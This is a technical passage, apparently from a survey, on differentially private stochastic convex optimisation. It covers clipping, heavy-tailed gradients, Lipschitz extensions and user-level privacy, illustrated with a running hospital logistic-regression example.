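Gradients on real data rarely have a known bound, so practitioners clip them. For general losses, the clipped gradients may not be the gradients of any function, so it is unclear what the algorithm minimises. Song and colleagues showed that convex generalised linear models avoid this problem. Their gradient is a number times $x$, and clipping only limits the size of that number. Because the loss is convex, the number never decreases as the prediction $\langle w, x\rangle$ grows, even after clipping. The clipped gradients are therefore the gradients of another convex loss, which matches the original where the gradient is within the clipping threshold and is linear in the prediction elsewhere, like a Huberised loss.

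With clipping threshold $B$, noisy gradient descent minimises this new loss with an excess risk of order $B\|w^*\|\sqrt r/(\varepsilon n)$, where $w^*$ is now the minimiser of the new loss. A lower threshold reduces the noise, but it also moves the minimiser. Song and colleagues give examples where a threshold far below $L$ leaves a constant error on the original loss, even as the number of records grows.

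## Heavy-tailed data

Nearly every bound so far contains the Lipschitz constant $L$. This constant is infinite for linear regression with the squared loss and unbounded features, because the length of the gradient $(\langle w,x\rangle - y)\,x$ grows with the square of the length of $x$.

A large finite $L$ is nearly as bad. Suppose the hospital fits its logistic regression to raw laboratory values. Most measurement vectors $x$ have length about 1, but a length of 100 is possible. The gradient can be as long as $x$, so $L = 100$, and the privacy term rises from 0.0012 to 0.12 even if no patient in the data has a vector that long. Data like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

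### Moments in place of a maximum

Let $A(z)$ be the length of the longest gradient that record $z$ produces anywhere in $W$. The usual replacement for $L$ is a bound on the average of a power of $A(z)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(z)^k\big] \le G_k^k \quad\text{for some } k \ge 2.$$

$G_k$ increases with $k$ and never exceeds $L$. For example, if $A(z)$ exceeds $s$ with probability $s^{-5}$ for every $s \ge 1$, then $L$ is infinite, but $G_2$ is 1.29 and $G_4$ is 1.50. Among 100,000 patients, the largest gradient norm is typically about 11. In linear regression, bounding the $k$-th moment of the gradient requires bounding the $2k$-th moment of the features.

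Some papers bound the moments of individual components of the gradient instead of the moments of its length. Kamath, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Improved Rates for Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Data*, assume that the $k$-th central moment of each coordinate is at most 1. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Private Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data*, assume a similar bound for the component along every unit vector. The gradient can still be long under either assumption. For example, if each of the hospital's 1,000 coordinates is $+1$ or $-1$, the gradient has length about 32. Coordinate moments of at most 1 allow $G_k$ to be as large as $\sqrt d$, so rates under these assumptions carry an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ that comes only from normalising the components instead of the length.

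The gap between pure and concentrated privacy also depends on the moment assumption. In Kamath and colleagues' comparison of results on mean estimation, the best known errors under the two definitions have the same order when the moments are bounded in every direction. When only the coordinates have bounded moments, pure privacy needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many records as concentrated privacy.

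### Choosing a clipping threshold

Clipping shortens each record's gradient to length $C$ if it is longer than that threshold. Replacing one record then changes the average gradient by at most $2C/n$, whatever the data. Noisy gradient descent with clipped gradients is therefore private for any loss when the noise is scaled to $C$ instead of the Lipschitz constant $L$.

But clipping makes the average gradient systematically wrong. It changes a gradient $X$ by $\|X\| - C$ if $X$ is longer than $C$, and otherwise not at all. By Markov's inequality, the average change is at most

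$$\int_C^\infty \Pr\big[\|X\| > s\big]\,ds \;\le\; \int_C^\infty \frac{G_k^k}{s^k}\,ds \;=\; \frac{G_k^k}{(k-1)\,C^{k-1}}.$$

In the analysis of gradient descent, an error of length $b$ in every gradient adds at most $bD$ to the excess risk, since no point of $W$ is further than $D$ from the minimiser. The noise adds an error of order $DC\sqrt d/(n\sqrt\rho)$, however many steps the algorithm takes. With constants dropped, the two together are

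$$D\left(\frac{C\sqrt d}{n\sqrt\rho} + \frac{G_k^k}{C^{k-1}}\right).$$

They are equal at $C = G_k\,(n\sqrt\rho/\sqrt d)^{1/k}$. Adding the sampling term gives the rate

$$\frac{G_2D}{\sqrt n} + G_kD\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\sqrt\rho}\right)^{1-\frac1k}.$$

Under approximate privacy, $1/\sqrt\rho$ becomes $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. The table shows the results for the running example with $G_k = 1$, where the sampling term is 0.0032.

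| Moment bound | Clipping threshold | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 2$ | 29 | 0.034 |
| $k = 3$ | 9.5 | 0.011 |
| $k = 4$ | 5.4 | 0.0063 |
| $k = 8$ | 2.3 | 0.0027 |
| bounded gradients | 1 | 0.0012 |

With the constants from the analysis of noisy gradient descent included, the bound on the empirical error is 0.12 for $k = 2$ and 0.019 for $k = 4$, compared with 0.0034 for bounded gradients.

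With only two moments ($k = 2$), the privacy and sampling terms both fall like $1/\sqrt n$, so for fixed $\delta$ the privacy term stays about eleven times as large at any sample size. The two terms are equal at about 1.6 million patients for $k = 4$, and at about 14,000 for bounded gradients.

The threshold has to balance the bias against the noise that remains after averaging over all the steps. Balancing the bias against the much larger noise in a single step makes the threshold too low. The noise averages out over the steps, but the bias does not, because it can point in the same direction at every step. Kamath and colleagues identified this problem. For a model with one weight, $k = 4$ and the hospital's $\rho$ and $n$, the single-step choice gives an error of order 0.017, and the better choice gives one of order 0.0008.

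The threshold also depends on $G_k$, so the hospital has to know a bound on $G_k$ in advance. Lowy notes that this assumption is standard for heavy-tailed private optimisation and leaves methods without it to future work.

### Rare, long records

No private algorithm can improve on this rate by more than constant or logarithmic factors. The lower-bound proof for bounded gradients uses a dataset with a few informative records and padding records that cancel out. With heavy tails, the informative records can have larger norms when there are fewer of them.

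Let each record be zero with probability $1-p$, and otherwise a vector of length $a$ in a hidden direction. The loss is linear over a ball, so the algorithm has to find that direction. The $k$-th moment of the gradient length is $pa^k$, so $a$ can be as large as $G_kp^{-1/k}$. With this choice, the mean of the records has length $pa = G_kp^{1-1/k}$, and an algorithm that cannot find the direction has an excess risk of order $D$ times this length.

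About $np$ of the $n$ records are informative. Under zCDP, an algorithm needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d/\rho}$ informative records to find the direction, so setting $p = \sqrt d/(n\sqrt\rho)$ gives a lower bound equal to the privacy term above. In the running example with $k = 4$, about 118 of the 100,000 records are informative, each of length 5.4. The clipping threshold is also 5.4, because longer gradients would be too rare for a private algorithm to learn from.

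Kamath and colleagues proved the bound for moments of the gradient's coordinates, using a version of Fano's inequality for zCDP. In 2023 Lowy and Razaviyayn proved it for moments of the gradient norm.

### How the upper bounds improved

Researchers took several years to match the lower bound, mostly because guarantees on the sample are hard to extend to the population. Gradient descent that reuses its records averages their gradients at points $w_t$ that depend on those same records, so the proof needs a gradient estimate that is accurate at every point of $W$ at once.

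The first paper on the problem was *On Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data* (2020), by Wang, Xiao and colleagues. They assumed smooth losses and bounded second moments of each coordinate. Kamath and colleagues found that the analysis underestimated the dependence on the dimension, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues confirmed. The corrected rate for convex losses is $(d^3/(\varepsilon^2n))^{1/3}$. For the hospital this is about 22, while weights chosen without any data have an error of order 1 in the same units.

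Kamath and colleagues also assumed smooth losses, but they covered every $k \ge 2$ and proved better rates. For strongly convex losses, their upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. For other convex losses, their sampling term is $d/\sqrt n$, which is $\sqrt d$ times too large, and their privacy term is $d^{1-1/k}$ times too large. For $k = 2$, a second estimator can match the lower bound in either term, but not in both at once.

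Zhao and colleagues traced the excess to rare failures of the gradient estimate. The proof covers $W$ with a grid whose size is exponential in $d$, so the estimate can fail at each point with probability at most about $\beta = e^{-d}$. The squared error of the earlier estimate grew like $d\ln(1/\beta)$, which is $d^2$ at this $\beta$. A sharper analysis of plain clipping gives $d + \ln(1/\beta)$, which is about $2d$.

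Plain clipping still leaves one extra term in the error bound, which matters when $\varepsilon$ is above about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for the hospital. Zhao and colleagues removed it with a more elaborate estimate. They split the records into random groups, add noise to each group's average, and start from an arbitrary centre. In each round they look for the direction in which at least 90% of the group averages lie as far as possible from the centre, and move the centre a quarter of that distance along it. Because the result doesn't depend on the order of the groups, it hides which group a patient was in, which strengthens the privacy guarantee.

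Their proof uses $800\ln(1/\beta)$ groups. Covering a 1,000-dimensional set would need about 800,000 of them, more than the hospital has patients. The rate is also claimed to be optimal, but the lower bound it matches is for coordinate moments. That bound uses rare vectors whose coordinates are all equally large, and along such a vector's own direction the $k$-th moment is of order $d^{k/2}$ instead of 1. These vectors violate the stricter assumption of Zhao and colleagues, so a better rate may be possible under it.

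For moments of the gradient length, Lowy and Razaviyayn had the best rate before 2024, with the exponent $1 - 2/k$ instead of $1 - 1/k$. The smaller exponent raises the hospital's privacy term from 0.0063 to 0.034 for $k = 4$, and makes the bound trivial for $k = 2$. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Asi, Liu and Tian, 2024) attributes the smaller exponent to the analysis, which used a moment of order $2k$ to bound the average of the squared clipping bias over all possible samples.

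The table lists the rates with constants, logarithms and factors of $\ln(1/\delta)$ dropped. The diameter and the moment bounds are 1.

| Work | Bounded moments | Excess population risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | each coordinate, $k = 2$ | $\left(\dfrac{d^3}{\varepsilon^2n}\right)^{1/3}$ |
| Kamath and colleagues | each coordinate | $\dfrac{d}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt d\left(\dfrac{d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1-1/k}$ |
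| Zhao and colleagues | every direction | $\sqrt{\dfrac dn} + \sqrt d\left(\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1-1/k}$ |
| Lowy and Razaviyayn | gradient length | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt n} + \left(\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1-2/k}$ |
| Asi and colleagues | gradient length | $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt n} + \left(\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1-1/k}$ |

### Many small solutions and a majority

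Asi and colleagues reached the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors, without assuming smoothness. They required each private run to succeed only slightly more often than not, which let them avoid the average over samples. By Markov's inequality, the clipping bias on a random sample is at most five times the bound on its average with probability at least four fifths. This argument uses only the $k$-th moment.

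Their method adapts the localisation that Feldman and colleagues used for bounded gradients. In phase $i$ it uses about $n/2^i$ fresh records and looks for the minimiser $w_i^*$ of

$$F(w) + \frac{\lambda_i}{2}\|w - w_{i-1}\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i = 32^i\lambda,$$

where $w_{i-1}$ is the previous output. Each phase has three steps:

1. Split the phase's records into $J$ separate blocks.
2. On each block of $m$ records, run noisy gradient descent on the penalised average loss. Clip the records' gradients but not the gradient of the penalty.
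3. Choose one of the $J$ results by geometric aggregation.

With probability at least 0.55, a block's result lies within a distance of order

$$R = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left(G_k\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{m\sqrt\rho}\Big)^{1-\frac1k} + \frac{G_2}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

of $w_i^*$. With enough blocks, more than 51% of the results are almost certainly that close. Aggregation finds, for each result, the smallest ball around it that contains 51% of all the results, and returns the result with the smallest ball. A good result has a ball of radius at most $2R$, so the winner's ball is no larger. Two sets that each contain 51% of the results must overlap, so the winner's ball contains a good result. The winner is therefore within $3R$ of $w_i^*$.

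The aggregation causes no additional privacy loss, because each patient's record is in only one block of one phase, and every step after that block's private run uses only differentially private outputs.

The proof that the phases work needs only two facts. First, because $w_i^*$ minimises the penalised loss, $F(w_i^*)$ exceeds $F(w_{i-1}^*)$ by at most $\frac{\lambda_i}{2}\|w_{i-1}^* - w_{i-1}\|^2$. Second, the distance $\|w_{i-1}^* - w_{i-1}\|$ is of order $4^{i-1}\Delta/\lambda_{i-1}$, where $\Delta$ is $\lambda R$ for a run on $n/J$ records. Each phase therefore contributes half as much error as the one before, and the total is of order $\Delta^2/\lambda + \lambda D^2$. Setting $\lambda = \Delta/D$ makes this $D\Delta$, which is the optimal rate.

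The hospital cannot use this method because its constants are too large. For a failure probability of 1%, the proof requires about 2,500 blocks, so each block in the first phase has 20 patients. The algorithm also needs order $\max(n^2, n^3\rho/d)$ gradients, or about 17 billion.

For strongly convex losses, the same approach squares both terms of the rate, as it does for bounded gradients. The discussion of localisation covered rates under weaker growth conditions. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* proves rates for the setting where each person contributes many records, which the next section covers.

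### When each record's limit is known

The hospital's logistic regression allows a much simpler method. The norm of a record's gradient is at most the norm of its measurement vector $x$, so the hospital can compute a bound for each patient before the optimisation starts. Asi and colleagues replace the loss of every record whose bound exceeds $C$ with zero, then run any private algorithm for $C$-Lipschitz losses.

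The change in the population loss has a small slope. Between two points of $W$, it varies by at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(z)\,\mathbf 1\{A(z) > C\}\big] \le \frac{G_k^k}{C^{k-1}}$$

per unit of distance, which adds at most $D$ times this amount to the excess risk. (The paper also divides by $k-1$, which is correct for clipping but not for dropping a record.) The method has the optimal rate without extra logarithms.

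Phased SGD can serve as the private algorithm. Its noise depends on $C$, while its sampling term involves only the average squared gradient length, which is at most $G_2^2$. With $G_4 = 1$ and the constants from the corrected analysis of phased SGD, the best threshold is about 3.2 and the guaranteed error is about 0.12, compared with 0.028 for gradients bounded by 1.

For general smooth losses, clipping inside a fast algorithm can invalidate the privacy analysis. The analysis of phased SGD, for instance, relies on a gradient step on a shared record never moving two runs further apart, and a clipped step can do so. For example, with the loss $5w_1^2 + \frac12w_2^2$, a step size of 0.2 and a clipping threshold of 1, an ordinary step from $(1, 5)$ and $(0.5, 4.5)$ reduces the distance between the points from 0.71 to 0.64. A clipped step increases it to 0.72, because clipping shrinks the two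 gradients by different factors.

Asi and colleagues handle this by privately counting how often the algorithm clips and stopping it if it clips too often. The algorithm takes nearly linear time and has a nearly optimal rate for $\beta$ up to about $\frac{G_k}{D}\varepsilon^{1.5}\sqrt{n/d}$ (ignoring logarithms), which is 10 for the hospital. This difficulty does not arise in generalised linear models, where clipping changes only the multiplier of $x$.

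### Pure privacy without clipped gradients

Under pure privacy, noisy gradient descent has an error of order $CD\sqrt{d/(\varepsilon n)}$ instead of the optimal $CDd/(\varepsilon n)$, even when no gradient is longer than $C$. Balancing this against the clipping bias gives

$$G_kD\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{\frac12\left(1-\frac1k\right)},$$

which has half the optimal exponent. For $k = 4$ the hospital's privacy term would be 0.18, while the lower bound from rare, long records has order 0.032.

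Lowy closed this gap in April 2026. Output perturbation adds noise only once, so it avoids the cost of composition, but it needs a loss with bounded slope. He therefore replaced the loss itself with its Lipschitz extension,

$$f_C(w, z) = \inf_{y\in W}\big[f(y,z) + C\|w - y\|\big].$$

Liu and Lu used this formula to extend a loss beyond $W$ without changing it inside. Here $C$ is smaller than the steepest slope of some records' losses, so the formula flattens those losses where their slope exceeds $C$. The resulting loss $f_C$ is convex, has Lipschitz constant $C$ and never exceeds $f$. For example, the formula turns the loss $w^2/2$ on a wide interval into the Huberised loss, which is $w^2/2$ for $|w| \le C$ and $C|w| - C^2/2$ otherwise.

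### The gap between the loss and its extension

The extension lies below the original loss by at most $D\cdot\max(A(z) - C,\,0)$, because moving from $w$ to $y$ reduces $f$ by at most $A(z)\|w-y\|$ and adds a penalty of $C\|w-y\|$. The average gap over the records is at most $DG_k^k/((k-1)C^{k-1})$, by the same integral as for clipping.

Lowy applied output perturbation to the extended loss within the phases and blocks of Asi and colleagues. On a block of $m$ records with penalty $\lambda$, the noise has length of order $Cd/(\lambda\varepsilon m)$. A gap of size $B$ in a $\lambda$-strongly convex objective can move the minimiser by up to $\sqrt{2B/\lambda}$. The distance from the target is therefore at most of order

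$$\frac{Cd}{\lambda\varepsilon m} + \sqrt{\frac{DG_k^k}{\lambda C^{k-1}}}.$$

The optimal rate requires a distance of $R_\star = \frac{G_k}{\lambda}\big(\frac{d}{\varepsilon m}\big)^{1-1/k}$, and the second term is too large for that unless $D$ is small.

The solution is to shrink the set by repeating output perturbation. After one round, the minimiser probably lies in a known ball around the noisy answer. The next round takes the infimum over that ball instead of all of $W$, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the ball's diameter. Ignoring constants, a radius of $M$ times $R_\star$ becomes $M^{1/(k+1)}$ times $R_\star$ after the next round. For $k = 4$, a radius 1,000 times too large becomes 4 times too large after one round and 1.3 times after two. Giving the later rounds most of the privacy budget keeps the repetition from adding logarithmic factors to the error.

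A sharper bound on the shift of the minimiser would give the same rate without this recursion. The extension equals the original loss for every record with $A(z) \le C$. For any other record, the difference $f - f_C$ changes by at most $A(z) + C \le 2A(z)$ per unit of distance. The average difference therefore has expected slope at most $2G_k^k/C^{k-1}$, so by strong convexity the minimiser shifts by at most $2G_k^k/(\lambda C^{k-1})$ in expectation. Balancing this shift against the noise gives a distance of order $R_\star$ in a single round on all of $W$.

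### The rate under pure privacy

With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the excess population risk of Lowy's algorithm is of order

$$G_kD\left(\frac{d\ln(1/\gamma)}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1-\frac1k} + G_2D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

Ignoring the factor $\ln(1/\gamma)$, the hospital's privacy term is 0.1 for $k = 2$ and 0.032 for $k = 4$, compared with 0.01 for bounded gradients.

Barber and Duchi had proved a matching lower bound on the expected error in 2014 by applying the packing argument to rare, long records. Finding the hidden direction takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ of these informative records, so their probability $p$ can be as large as $d/(\varepsilon n)$. Lowy extended the argument to errors that occur with small probability $\gamma$. An algorithm needs more informative records to identify the direction with probability $1-\gamma$, so the bound contains $d + \ln(1/\gamma)$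 in place of $d$.

The upper bound contains the product $d\ln(1/\gamma)$, so for a failure probability of 1% and $k = 4$, the hospital's upper bound is about three times the lower bound, ignoring constants. Lowy lists closing this gap as an open problem. He also considered using a general-purpose method from 2025 to convert an existing zCDP algorithm to pure privacy, but this adds further logarithmic factors.

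### Computing the extension

Pure privacy allows no failures, however rare, so the solver must always reach its required accuracy. Evaluating $f_C$ at a point is an optimisation problem over $W$. Lowy proved that a fixed, finite set of queries cannot solve it exactly in general. For any such set in a high enough dimension, two smooth convex losses can have the same value and derivatives at every query point but different extensions.

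His algorithm avoids evaluating the extension. It minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big[f(y_i, z_i) + C\|w - y_i\|\big] + \frac\lambda2\|w - w_0\|^2$$

over $w$ and all the $y_i$ at once, where $w_0$ is the centre of the penalty. This function is convex in all its variables together, and any near-minimiser contains a near-minimiser $w$ of the extended objective. The solver is a projected gradient method that sets its step sizes from the gradients it has seen so far. It stops when their total squared length proves that the answer is accurate enough, so it does not need to know the Lipschitz constant.

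The running time depends on the steepest loss in the sample. By Markov's inequality, the largest $A(z)$ among $m$ records is at most $G_k(m/q)^{1/k}$ with probability at least $1-q$, so the time is polynomial with high probability. It is always polynomial if the worst-case $L$ is finite and at most polynomial in the other parameters. It is also always polynomial for hinge and absolute-value losses on balls, ellipsoids and polytopes, even with infinite $L$, because solving a standard type of convex program gives approximate gradients of the extension, and these gradients have length at most $C$.

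In the general case, the privacy guarantee covers the output but not the running time, so an observer who could time the computation might learn whether the data contained an extreme record.

The method runs in polynomial time but is still far from practical. A single run on all the hospital's records, with $k = 4$ and $\lambda$ set for the optimal rate, would involve about 100 million variables, and the worst-case bound is roughly $10^{26}$ steps. Lowy leaves open whether a version of the method could train real models.

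## Protecting all the records of one person

So far each patient has had one record. Suppose instead that each of the hospital's $n = 100{,}000$ patients has $m = 100$ records, one per visit. The guarantees above hide any single visit, but 100 visits together can still reveal that a patient is in the data. User-level privacy uses the same inequality but widens the definition of neighbours to include datasets that differ in all $m$ records of one person.

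### What group privacy costs

Group privacy gives this guarantee without a new algorithm. Under zCDP, an algorithm with parameter $\rho$ for single records has parameter $m^2\rho$ for groups of $m$, so the hospital can run it with $\rho/m^2$. This multiplies the noise by $m$. The dataset now has $nm$ records, which divides the effect of the noise by $m$ again. The two factors cancel, and the rate is

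$$LD\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right).$$

For the hospital, the sampling term is 0.00032 and the privacy term is 0.0012. The extra visits make the sampling term ten times smaller but do not change the privacy term. If the hospital protected only single visits, the privacy term would be 0.000012, a hundred times smaller.

For ERM, no algorithm can improve on this in general, because each person might hold $m$ copies of one record, which turns the problem back into ERM with $n$ records (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021, *Learning with User-Level Privacy*). Any gain therefore depends on an assumption about the data, usually that all $nm$ records are independent draws from the same distribution. The accuracy bounds rely on this assumption, but the privacy guarantee must hold for any data.

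### Averages that lie close together

A single gradient can lie anywhere in a ball of radius $L = 1$. The average of one patient's 100 independent gradients typically lies within $L/\sqrt m = 0.1$ of the population gradient, so the patients' averages cluster tightly. If every average were certain to lie within $\tau$ of the centre, replacing one patient would move the overall mean by at most $2\tau/n$ instead of $2L/n$. But some patient's records may be very unusual, and the noise must be large enough to hide that patient too.

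Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, solve this by removing outliers before they add noise. Each step of their gradient descent does the following:

1. Average each person's gradients.
2. Count how many averages lie within $\tau$ of each person's own. Add noise to the mean count and compare it with a threshold of about $4n/5$. If it is too low, stop and return the starting point.
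3. Otherwise, keep each person with a probability that depends on how many averages lie within $2\tau$ of theirs. The probability is 0 below $n/2$, 1 from $2n/3$ upwards, and rises in a straight line in between.
4. Average the people who remain and add Gaussian noise proportional to $\tau/n$.

Any two people who remain each have more than half of all the averages within $2\tau$ of their own, so they share a neighbour and their averages lie within $4\tau$ of each other. Replacing one person changes everybody else's count of neighbours by at most one. The probability of keeping someone rises gradually with this count, so each probability changes only slightly, whereas a sharp cut-off could let one person push many others out at once. Except with tiny probability, the groups kept from two datasets that differ in one person therefore differ in only a few people, and the average moves by order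 $\tau/n$ up to logarithms. If the records are independent draws, the filter almost certainly removes nobody and adds no bias.

With $\tau$ of order $L/\sqrt m$, the privacy term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt m$, and the rate becomes

$$LD\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m}\right).$$

Levy and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, by reducing the problem to estimating the mean of a Gaussian. The average of $m$ Gaussian records contains all their information about the mean, so a person with $m$ records is equivalent to a person with one record whose standard deviation is $\sqrt m$ times smaller.

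For the hospital, the sampling term is 0.00032 and the privacy term is 0.00012, both a tenth of their size with one record per patient. Privacy still adds a little over a third to the sampling error, and it still becomes the larger term at about 7,200 measurements. More patients would help more than extra visits. With ten million patients and one record each, the sampling term would be the same but the privacy term would be 0.000012.

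The proven bounds need many more records per person than this. Asi and Liu's theorem sets $\tau$ to $L/\sqrt m$ times a logarithmic factor, which is about 70 for the hospital. This makes $\tau$ about 7, but no gradient is longer than 1. The theorem improves on group privacy only when each patient has several thousand records.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for a hospital, because one patient's visits resemble each other more than they resemble another patient's. If patients' long-run average gradients lie about 0.3 from the population gradient, the spread of their averages stays near 0.3 however many visits each patient has. With a $\tau$ well below that, the test in step 2 fails and the algorithm returns its starting point. Levy and colleagues allow people's distributions to differ slightly, but they note that extra records per person don't help when the distributions are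 arbitrary.

### Reusing the same people at every step

The averages cluster at any fixed $w$, but gradient descent chooses $w_t$ using the same people's data. Levy and colleagues therefore proved that the averages cluster at every point of $W$ at once, within a radius that can be $\sqrt d$ times larger. Their algorithm privately finds an interval that contains most of the values in each coordinate, clips the values to it and adds noise. Its worst-case privacy term is of order $d\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n\sqrt m)$, or 0.0037 for the hospital. That is worse than group privacy whenever $m$ is below $d$.

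*User-level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily and Sun, 2023) removed the factor $\sqrt d$ by using the privacy of $w_t$. By Bayes' rule, seeing a purely private output changes the probability an observer assigns to any value of one person's data by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. If a person's average falls outside the cluster with probability $\gamma$ at a fixed point, it therefore does so at $w_t$ with probability at most $e^{2\varepsilon}\gamma + \delta$, where $\delta$ allows for approximate privacy. The radius depends on $\gamma$ only through a logarithm, so the larger probability barely increases the radius.

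Their theorem requires at least $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ people, a $\beta$-smooth loss and a limit on $m$. Ignoring logarithms, the hospital meets these conditions for $\beta$ up to about 316. With a billion weights, $\beta$ could be at most about 0.003, which excludes even logistic regression. They also studied the local model, in which people randomise their own data before sending it to the hospital. The optimal error in this model is of order $\sqrt{d/(nm\varepsilon^2)}$, or 0.01 for the hospital, and extra records help as much as extra people.

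In *On User-Level Private Convex Optimization*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023) gave the first bounds in which the minimum number of people required does not depend on the dimension. They used the fact that deleting one person's data usually moves the minimiser of a strongly convex loss very little. Their method does not need the loss to be smooth, but it takes super-polynomial time, and its privacy term grows like $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$.

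Asi and Liu reached the optimal rate in polynomial time with about $\ln(mnd/\delta)/\varepsilon$ people. For the hospital, this is 37 people, or about 4,000 with the constants in their proof. Earlier methods divided the privacy budget among $T$ steps and needed about $\sqrt T/\varepsilon$ people to find the cluster at each step. The test in step 2 uses AboveThreshold, a standard tool that can report "above the threshold" any number of times while using the privacy budget of a single test. Its noise grows only logarithmically with $T$.

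The long runs also let the algorithm handle losses with kinks. On smooth losses, the error of gradient descent depends on the variance of the gradient, which falls by a factor of $m$ when a person's $m$ records are averaged. On losses with kinks, the error depends on the gradient's average squared length, which averaging need not reduce. The algorithm therefore smooths the loss slightly and takes about $(mn)^2$ steps.

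Reaching a given error requires some minimum number of people. By group privacy, replacing all $n$ people changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon n}$ under pure privacy, so an algorithm that must choose between two opposite answers is sometimes wrong. Levy and colleagues proved that the error is at least of order $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ even when each person has infinitely many records.

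### Towards one gradient per record

The table compares methods for smooth losses, and its formulas omit logarithms. The gradient counts for the user-level methods assume $\varepsilon = 1$, $\beta = L/D$ and as many weights as people. The error column uses the hospital's 1,000 weights and includes the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$.

| Method | Privacy term | Hospital | Gradients for $n = 100{,}000$, $m = 100$ |
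|---|---|---|---|
| Group privacy with phased SGD | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.0012 | $mn$, 10 million |
| Bassily and Sun | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m}$ | 0.00012 | $mn^{3/2}$, 3.2 billion |
| Asi and Liu | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m}$ | 0.00012 | $(mn)^{3/2}$, 32 billion |
| *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, optimal version | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m}$ | 0.00012 | $(mn)^{9/8}$, 75 million |
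| The same paper, linear-time version | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\sqrt{nm}}$ | 0.037 | $mn$, 10 million |
| Ghazi and colleagues, 2026 | $\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m}$ | 0.00012 | nearly $mn$, 10 million |

For losses with kinks, the 2024 paper reduced the count from $(mn)^3$, or $10^{21}$, to about 2.4 billion. Its algorithm samples a batch of people at each step and uses accelerated gradient descent to take fewer steps.

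Its linear-time version filters finished solutions instead of gradients. It runs stochastic gradient descent separately on groups of people, discards outlying solutions and adds noise to the average of the rest. Two independent runs of $T$ steps can end a distance of order $\eta L\sqrt T$ apart, while the noise in phased SGD only has to hide a shift of $2L\eta$. The linear-time version therefore adds so much noise that it beats group privacy only if each person has more records than there are people.

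Phased SGD cannot just filter outliers from its gradients, because its privacy proof requires that two runs never move further apart when they process the same data. Nobody knew whether a step with outlier removal could have that property until Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found one based on the median in *Linear-Time User-Level DP-SCO via Robust Statistics*. If each number in a list moves by at most some amount, so does the median. The median is a biased estimate of the mean, so they use the mean when it is within a set distance of the median, and otherwise move it to the nearest value within that distance. In one dimension, this correction also keeps the runs from moving further apart.

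They apply the filter to each coordinate, so their theorem measures distance by the largest coordinate difference. For the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and gradient entries of at most 1, the error is of order

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^2n\sqrt m}.$$

Their lower bound has $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$. The theorem also requires every record's Hessian to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the other absolute entries in its row. The Hessian of a logistic loss is a multiple of $xx^\top$, which cannot be diagonally dominant if $x$ has three or more non-zero entries, so the theorem does not cover the hospital's model. The filter does not extend to Euclidean distance, because the usual generalisation of the median to many dimensions can move further than the points do.

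At the 2026 meeting of COLT, a conference on learning theory, Ghazi and colleagues presented a nearly linear-time algorithm that achieves the optimal rate. It runs the sparse vector technique, the family of methods that includes AboveThreshold, inside the gradient descent loop. At each step, the algorithm uses a concentration score to find and filter out people whose gradients lie far from the rest. The paper bounds one person's influence through a new analysis of the privacy loss, without making every intermediate point private. When the gradients are well concentrated, the gradient estimate remains unbiased.

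### Heavy-tailed records

All these methods assume that no gradient is longer than $L$. In 2026 Lowy replaced this assumption with bounds $G_2$ and $G_k$ on the moments of the gradient length, in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*. The optimal excess population risk, up to logarithms, is $D$ times

$$\frac{G_2}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{G_2\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m} + \min\left\{G_2\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon nm}\Big)^{\frac12},\; G_k\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon nm}\Big)^{1-\frac1k}\right\},$$

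or $DG_2$ if that is smaller. The first two terms are the rate for bounded gradients. The third is the cost of rare, long gradients, and it equals the privacy term for $nm$ people with one record each.

The third term, which contains $G_k$, comes from clipping each person's average at radius $R$. A single record of length $a$ adds only $a/m$ to the average, so clipping causes a bias of order $G_k^k/(mR)^{k-1}$. The noise adds an error of order $R\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$, and choosing $R$ to balance the two gives the term. The radius must also be at least of order $G_2/\sqrt m$, or clipping would affect ordinary people's averages, and this minimum gives the second term. For the hospital with $k = 4$, the balanced radius is 0.17 and the minimum is 0.1.

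The table shows the cost of privacy for the hospital when $G_2 = G_k = 1$. The second term is 0.00012 in every row.

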